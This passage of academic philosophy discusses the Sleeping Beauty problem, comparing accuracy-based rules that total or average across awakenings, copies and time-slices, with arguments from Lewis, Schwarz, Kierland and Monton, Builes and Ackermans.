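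Lewis's answer was 2/3, which follows from Beauty's credences on waking by conditionalization. This rule drops the possibilities that the evidence rules out and rescales the rest. Removing Tuesday leaves 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails, which rescale to 2/3 and 1/3. Kierland and Monton reject this answer because they think conditionalization is sometimes inappropriate when people lose information about where they are in time. They give no conclusive argument against 2/3 and say only that they find it implausible.

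Schwarz (2025), in *Sleeping Beauty and the Demands of Non-ideal Rationality*, reaches 2/3 from accuracy itself. He evaluates a plan for changing one's beliefs by the accuracy it can be expected to produce, judged by the credences one has beforehand. Scoring only the Monday awakening would make Beauty certain on waking that it was Monday, and after tails she would be just as certain on Tuesday. He therefore counts every later state that results from the plan and averages where there are several:

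EV(μ) = Σ_w Cr₁(w) × [Σ_w′ V(μ(w′), w′)] / |s(w)|

Here μ is the plan, *w* is a situation the person might be in before the change, and Cr₁(*w*) is her credence that she is in it. The set *s*(*w*) contains the situations that follow *w* after the change, |*s*(*w*)| is their number, and *w*′ ranges over them. V measures how accurate the plan's credences are in *w*′, and higher values are better. On Sunday, the heads situation has one successor and the tails situation has two, so the heads successor has weight 1/2 and each tails successor has weight 1/4. Leaving out the division by |*s*(*w*)| would give the total rule.

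Now suppose that Beauty has those credences and is about to learn the day. Each of her three possible situations has one successor. If it is Monday, she will have the same credence after heads as after tails, so the part of the sum that concerns Monday is

½ V(heads) + ¼ V(tails) = ¾ × [⅔ V(heads) + ⅓ V(tails)]

where V(heads) and V(tails) are the accuracy of her Monday credences after each outcome. If V is strictly proper, the best credence in heads is 2/3. Schwarz gets the same answer if Beauty learns the day immediately on waking and settles her plan on Sunday, because the tails half of the weight is still divided between Monday and Tuesday.

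The disagreement comes from that division. Kierland and Monton average over the moments at which Beauty has her present evidence. Only one such moment follows tails, so it gets the full half assigned to tails. Schwarz averages over all the successors, whatever they learn, so the Tuesday awakening still gets a quarter.

Bostrom sides with 1/2 and argues that this needn't conflict with conditionalization. He treats Beauty before and after she learns the day as different stages of one person. The later stage knows that it has been told the day, whereas the earlier stage knew that it hadn't been. So the earlier stage's credence in heads given that it is Monday can be 2/3 while the later stage's credence in heads is 1/2. He also thinks Lewis's approach fails in more extreme cases. If tails leads to a million extra awakenings, learning that it is Monday would make Beauty's credence in heads 1,000,001/1,000,002,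 even if nobody has tossed the coin yet.

However, keeping the credence at 1/2 has odd results in other cases. *To sleep, perchance to have indiscriminable collocated awakenings* describes a prize that is equally likely to be behind any of three doors. Beauty wakes only on Monday if it is behind the first door, only on Tuesday if it is behind the second, and on both days if it is behind the third. On waking, an averager has credence 1/3 in the third door. Learning that it is Monday rules out the second door, and learning that it is Tuesday rules out the first. Averaging only over moments with her present evidence would raise her credence in the third door to 1/2 whichever day it was, so she would know in advance that she was about to become more confident in it. Averaging over all successors keeps her credence at 1/3, while a totaller starts at 1/2 and stays there.

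A variant that Kierland and Monton themselves describe causes similar trouble. Beauty wears blue pyjamas on one day and red on the other, and she doesn't know which comes first. They say this changes nothing essential about the problem. But suppose she wakes in blue. After tails, she was certain to wear blue at some awakening, while after heads she had only an even chance of wearing it. If she averages only over moments with her present evidence, her credence in heads falls to 1/3, and red pyjamas would have the same effect.

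| How Beauty combines accuracy | On waking | After learning that it is Monday | After seeing the pyjamas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| Average over all successors | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/2 |
| Average over moments with the same evidence | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Briggs objects to the Halfer Rule, which gives the credences in the last row, because irrelevant details can change the credences it produces. An averager who wants the pyjamas to make no difference can follow Schwarz, but must then accept a credence of 2/3 in heads for a fair coin that may not have been tossed yet.

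## Reasons for totalling or averaging across believers

Kierland and Monton offer a reason for each rule. A totalling Beauty cares about being right whenever she has an opinion about the coin. If the coin lands tails, she has two such occasions, and both count because an error on either is her own. An averaging Beauty cares only about the opinion she has now. She doesn't know which awakening this is, so her best estimate of that opinion's inaccuracy is the average over the awakenings it might be. Kierland and Monton find no conclusive argument for either aim and conclude that both are permissible. Pettigrew came to a similar view in an unpublished manuscript on self-locating belief. Builes, in *Time-Slice Rationality and Self-Locating Belief*, quotes a passage from it in which Pettigrew writes that he has seen no argument favouring one aim and finds it hard to imagine how such an argument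 would go.

Caring only about the accuracy of one's present opinion, which is the averager's reason, leads to a credence of 1/2 in heads only if tails has a probability of 1/2 on waking, and that is the point in dispute. Averaging over the two tails awakenings gives the inaccuracy of Beauty's opinion if the coin landed tails. For an overall estimate, she also needs to know how likely tails is now that she is awake, and Kierland and Monton use the coin's chance of 1/2. A thirder can also care only about her present opinion, but she gives each of the three possible awakenings a probability of 1/3, so she expects a credence of 1/3 in heads to be the most accurate.

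### Copies of a person

Kierland and Monton are less permissive when the extra believers are other people. In their Duplicating Beauty case, God tosses a fair coin at midnight on Sunday and, if it lands tails, creates an exact copy of Beauty on an exact copy of Earth. Maximising the total accuracy of both people gives a credence in heads of 1/3, and maximising their average accuracy gives 1/2. Kierland and Monton think only 1/2 is right here, because a person shouldn't make her own beliefs less accurate to improve someone else's. They accept that she might have an ethical reason to choose 1/3. For example, if Beauty and her copy were going to suffer pain in proportion to their inaccuracy, a utilitarian Beauty planning ahead on Sunday would want a credence of 1/3, because it minimises total pain.

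Totalling gives stranger results when there are more copies. If God creates 999 copies after tails, there is one Beauty after heads and 1,000 after tails, so totalling gives heads a credence of 1/1001. Kierland and Monton's draft gives 1/1000. Even if the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the credence in heads is below 1 per cent. Kierland and Monton also consider the hypothesis that the world splits into a billion duplicates every second. A totaller who starts with a credence of one in a billion in this hypothesis should reach about 1/2 after one second and near-certainty after two. The philosopher Frank Arntzenius, a thirder about duplicates, told them that he gives the hypothesis a credence of 0. They object that he could then never come to believe it, even if God came to Earth and told everyone it was true.

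In Schwarz's version, Fred lives on a planet called Sunday, which has two moons, Monday and Tuesday. While he sleeps, a teleporter will scan and destroy his body and rebuild it on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, it will also build a second Fred on Tuesday. Nobody tampers with Fred's memory, so we can compare averaging and totalling without the problem of forgetting. Averaging keeps his credence in tails at 1/2 when he wakes, while totalling raises it to 2/3.

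Schwarz thinks the rise is a mistake. On the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, people constantly split. By the same reasoning, someone undecided between that interpretation and a theory without splitting would grow ever more confident in many worlds without observing anything unexpected. Fred would also violate Reflection, the principle that a person's present credence should equal the credence she expects to have later. On Sunday he gives tails a credence of 1/2, although he knows that every Fred who wakes up will give it 2/3.

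A thirder about Beauty doesn't have to be a thirder about Fred. She can total over one person's awakenings but not over different people, which removes both objections if the rebuilt Freds are different people. She can also point to a difference in evidence that Schwarz himself mentions in a footnote. After heads, Beauty is asleep on Tuesday, but there is no Fred on the moon on Tuesday. Beauty's waking therefore rules out the possibility that the coin landed heads and it is Tuesday, while Fred's arguably rules out nothing.

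Averaging also leads to a predictable disagreement. Suppose that each Fred learns where he is soon after waking. Under Schwarz's rule, the Fred on Monday should then have a credence of 2/3 in heads, just as Beauty should when she learns that it is Monday. A Fred is certain to wake there, so the original Fred knows that this successor will disagree with him. Under totalling, the Fred on Monday has a credence of 1/2 and agrees with him. Schwarz can restore the match by including the Fred on Tuesday, who has a credence of 0 in heads, since the expected credence is then ½ × 2/3 + ½ × ½ × (2/3 + 0) = 1/2. But this calculation averages over the two Freds, so it assumes the rule it is meant to defend. Schwarz's own objection to totalling over copies needs no such assumption, because all the Freds have the same credence when they first wake, so that objection still stands.

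### Splitting into inaccurate believers

Schwarz also argues that totalling has a repugnant conclusion of its own. If every accuracy score is positive, totalling makes splitting into many people with highly inaccurate beliefs better than remaining one person with highly accurate ones. If every score is negative, it makes remaining one person with highly inaccurate beliefs better than splitting into many people with highly accurate ones. He finds it odd that the demands of epistemic rationality should depend on the sign of the scores.

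If the utility of a credence is 1 minus its Brier score, six people with credence 0.1 in a truth have a total utility of 1.14, which is higher than the 1 for one person who is certain of it. If the utility is simply minus the Brier score, one person with credence 0.1 has −0.81, which is higher than the total of −0.82 for 82 people with credence 0.9. Giving neutral credences a utility of zero avoids both results, because accurate credences then have positive utility and inaccurate ones have negative utility. But with a utility of 0.25 minus the Brier score, 26 people with credence 0.51 in a truth still outrank one person who is certain of it, by 0.257 to 0.25. This milder result is the epistemic repugnant conclusion with believers in place of propositions.

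But Beauty's credence doesn't affect how often she wakes, so she isn't choosing between populations, and the sign of the scores makes no difference to what she should believe. The same is true of Fred, since the coin alone determines how many of him there will be.

The sign would matter if Beauty's credence affected how often she woke. Suppose the researchers can measure her credence on Monday and, after tails, wake her on Tuesday only if her credence in heads was 0.4 or less. The totaller's best credence now depends on where zero lies:

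| Utility of a credence | Expected total at 1/3 | Expected total at 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 minus the Brier score | 0.042 | 0 |
| Minus the Brier score | −0.333 | −0.250 |

In the first row, a second awakening is worth having, so she should choose 1/3. In the second row, she does better to avoid it by choosing 1/2. However, beliefs with side effects on accuracy are a problem for accuracy-first epistemology in general. In an example of Schwarz's, you will lose all your geographical knowledge tonight unless you become confident that the moon is made of cheese. Holding one absurd belief reduces your accuracy less than losing a whole subject does, whether you total accuracy across propositions or average it.

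Pettigrew restricts judgments of rationality to comparisons between bodies of belief about the same propositions. A similar restriction for Sleeping Beauty would compare her credence only with alternatives that leave the number of awakenings after each outcome unchanged. All her alternatives in the standard problem meet this condition.

Totalling and averaging always give the same ranking of two bodies of belief on the same propositions, but they can rank Beauty's possible credences differently, because the number of awakenings depends on the coin. The dispute about Beauty is over how much weight each outcome of the coin toss should have, and the intuition that a crowd of poor believers is worse than one good believer doesn't settle that.

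The charge does undermine one defence of 1/3. Anyone who says that Beauty should maximise total accuracy because doing so makes a world epistemically better has to accept that 26 hesitant believers are better than one who is certain. A thirder could instead say that every awakening Beauty might be having deserves equal consideration, without claiming that extra awakenings are good. Schwarz says that averaging has none of these problems, but it has the opposite problem. If average accuracy is what makes a world epistemically better, one traveller who is certain of a truth is better than a million travellers with credence 0.99 in it.

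### Which later beliefs count

Schwarz averages only over the belief states that result directly from the belief change being assessed, because both rules can give the wrong credences when applied to a whole future. Suppose a fair coin toss tonight determines whether you die soon after waking tomorrow (heads) or live 10,000 more days (tails). After tails, tomorrow morning's credence contributes only a ten-thousandth of your lifetime average, since you will soon know that you survived. Under averaging, you should therefore wake up with a credence of 10,000/10,001 in heads. Totalling goes wrong if you will also forget that heads would have killed you, and so keep the same credence all your life. That credence then counts 10,000 times after tails and once after heads, so under totalling your credence in heads should be 1/10,001.

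Counting only direct successors avoids both results but makes Beauty's credence depend on details that seem irrelevant. Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, points out that Schwarz's researchers erase her memory only if the coin lands tails. Other authors describe the experiment differently. In Elga (2000), in *Self-locating belief and the Sleeping Beauty problem*, for instance, the researchers give her the drug after every awakening. Schwarz's rule gives a different answer for each version:

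| Version | When the researchers erase her memory | Best credence in heads |
|---|---|---|
| Schwarz | After Monday, only if tails | 1/2 |
| Lewis | After Monday, whatever the coin | 1/3 |
| Elga | After every awakening | 3/7 |

In Lewis's version, Beauty wakes on Wednesday after heads with no memory of Monday, so her beliefs that day also come directly from her Sunday plan. Heads therefore has two successors, Monday and Wednesday, with weights of 1/4 each. The two tails awakenings also have weights of 1/4 each, so all three awakenings in the experiment have equal weight. In Elga's version, tails has three successors with weights of 1/6 each, and the best credence in heads is (1/4) / (1/4 + 2/6) = 3/7. But whenever Beauty wakes in the experiment, she knows it isn't Wednesday, and what she will remember on Wednesday seems irrelevant to how the coin landed.

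Ackermans strengthens the objection by supposing that Beauty wakes on a million successive days after tails, forgetting each one. On every day except Monday and Tuesday, she learns the date at once. Her evidence on the first two days is the same as in the original problem, but those days now contribute only two millionths of the average after tails. Under Schwarz's rule, she should then be 99.9998 per cent confident in heads. Totalling gives 1/3 here and in all three versions in the table.

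Ackermans suggests, on Schwarz's behalf, repairing the rule by averaging only over successors that Beauty can't tell apart and adding up the results. This restores 1/2 in every version, but it also makes Beauty's credence depend on when she learns what day it is. If she learns that it is Monday the moment she wakes, the repaired rule gives heads a credence of 1/2. If she learns it a few minutes later, she conditionalizes her waking credences and her credence in heads becomes 2/3.

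Ackermans's own objection is that Beauty should care about her accuracy after she learns the day as well as before. A credence of 2/3 in heads after learning the day is too high to maximise her expected accuracy, as the repaired rule measures it from Sunday, so she should wake with a lower credence to compensate. If both stages count equally and she uses the Brier score, her best credence on waking is about 0.42. A totaller has no such conflict, because a waking credence of 1/3 is best whether she counts one stage or both.

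### Personal identity and time-slices

Builes thinks that a view called time-slice rationality can support averaging. On this view, what you should believe now doesn't depend directly on what you believe at other times, and your beliefs about your own past or future opinions matter in the same way as your beliefs about other people's. One attraction is that people don't need to solve the problem of personal identity to know what to believe. The view conflicts with the position of thirders who total only over their own awakenings. They answer 1/3 in Sleeping Beauty and 1/2 in Duplicating Beauty, although the cases differ only in whether the second believer is the same person.

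Builes holds that a time-slicer should care only about the accuracy of her present self and should therefore average over the selves she might be. He compares her to a selfish person who must choose between two societies without knowing who she will be in either. One has three members with well-being of 10, 20 and 30, and the other has two members at 25. The first has more total well-being, but she would choose the second because she can expect 25 there and only 20 in the first. If Beauty averages, her credence in heads is 1/2 both before and after she learns that it is Monday, which is known as double halfing.

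The analogy supports averaging within a world, but Beauty must also decide how likely each world is. Builes says in a footnote that, strictly speaking, the weights should be her credences in being each self. As before, a thirder who uses her own credences as weights gets 1/3. She could also be impartial by totalling over everyone in her situation, including duplicates.

Builes replies that such a thirder's view has unacceptable consequences elsewhere. Suppose that a chance event after the Big Bang determined whether history happens once or repeats for ever. A thirder who totals inaccuracy over everyone must be certain that history repeats, however small the chance was. Totalling only over one's own awakenings avoids this result, but it makes Beauty's credence in a coin toss depend on metaphysics. Suppose that after tails a surgeon replaces half of her body with duplicate parts on Monday night,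 and that she has a credence of 1/2 that the person who wakes on Tuesday will be her. Builes mixes the answers 1/2 and 1/3 to get a credence in heads of 5/12, but minimising her expected total inaccuracy gives 2/5, because she can expect one and a half awakenings of her own after tails. Either way, as he points out, she could change her credence in heads by reading journal articles about personal identity. If they lowered her credence in survival to 1/4, her credence in heads would rise from 2/5 to 4/9.

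Michael Titelbaum noticed in 2012 that double halfing also has an awkward consequence. Suppose the researchers also toss a fair coin on Tuesday, with no effect on anything. On waking, a double halfer gives credences of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 to the three awakenings, so her credence that *today's* coin lands heads is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/4 = 5/8. Yet she knows that her credence would be 1/2 if she learned that it was Monday or that it was Tuesday. A thirder's credence is already 1/3 + 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/2 before she learns the day. Ackermans (2025), in *A double-halfer embarrassment*, argues that double halfers must let the known chance guide Beauty's credence about Monday's coin but not about today's. Builes replies that time-slicers care more about keeping epistemology impersonal than about matching chances, so an odd credence about "today" needn't trouble them.

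### Accuracy and evidential support

Both rules may answer a different question from the one many thirders ask. Schwarz argues for 1/2 as the best way to change one's beliefs between Sunday and Monday, but he thinks Beauty's evidence on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. The description of the experiment equally supports the four combinations of heads or tails with Monday or Tuesday. Being awake rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, which leaves three equally supported combinations. Schwarz accepts the mismatch because he thinks people's beliefs should depend on their earlier beliefs and the risk of losing information, as well as on their present evidence.

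A variant that thirders often use shows clearly that the two questions differ. The researchers wake Beauty on both days however the coin lands, erasing her memory in between, but if it lands heads, she receives a signal shortly after waking on Tuesday. If no signal comes, she can rule out its being Tuesday after heads, and her credence in heads should fall from 1/2 to 1/3. Her evidence about the coin is then the same as in the original problem. But Schwarz's rule gives 1/3 in the variant and 1/2 in the original, because in the variant her new beliefs occur twice however the coin lands.

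Veritists can't easily treat evidential support as a separate standard, because they want to derive it from accuracy. If Schwarz is right that the evidence supports 1/3 for Beauty and arguably 1/2 for Fred, neither totalling nor averaging over all believers gives both answers. Totalling over one person's awakenings does if the rebuilt Freds are different people, but then the answers again depend on personal identity.

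Other arguments for 1/3 don't combine accuracy scores. Ackermans (2024), in *Sleeping Beauty*, imagines that Beauty has a lucid dream on each day of the experiment. In the 2026 paper's account, nothing connects the day with the coin while she dreams, so she gives heads a credence of 1/2, Monday a credence of 1/2, and each of the four combinations 1/4. When the researchers wake her, she rules out the combination of heads and Tuesday, and her credence in each of the other three rises to 1/3. Even if she didn't give the two days equal credence, her credence in heads must fall below 1/2 if she gave heads and Tuesday any credence in the dream.

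A halfer could reply that the original Beauty doesn't dream. Ackermans answers that the dream contains no evidence about the coin, and that a dreamless Beauty could work out what she would have believed in a dream. The argument depends on the researchers erasing Beauty's memory of Monday whichever way the coin lands. In Schwarz's version, a Beauty dreaming on Tuesday after heads would remember Monday, so a dreamer without such memories could already rule out heads and Tuesday, and waking would tell her nothing new. Schwarz's own reasoning about the evidence still gives 1/3 in that version, because it starts from the four combinations of coin result and day and doesn't rely on any belief Beauty has before she wakes.
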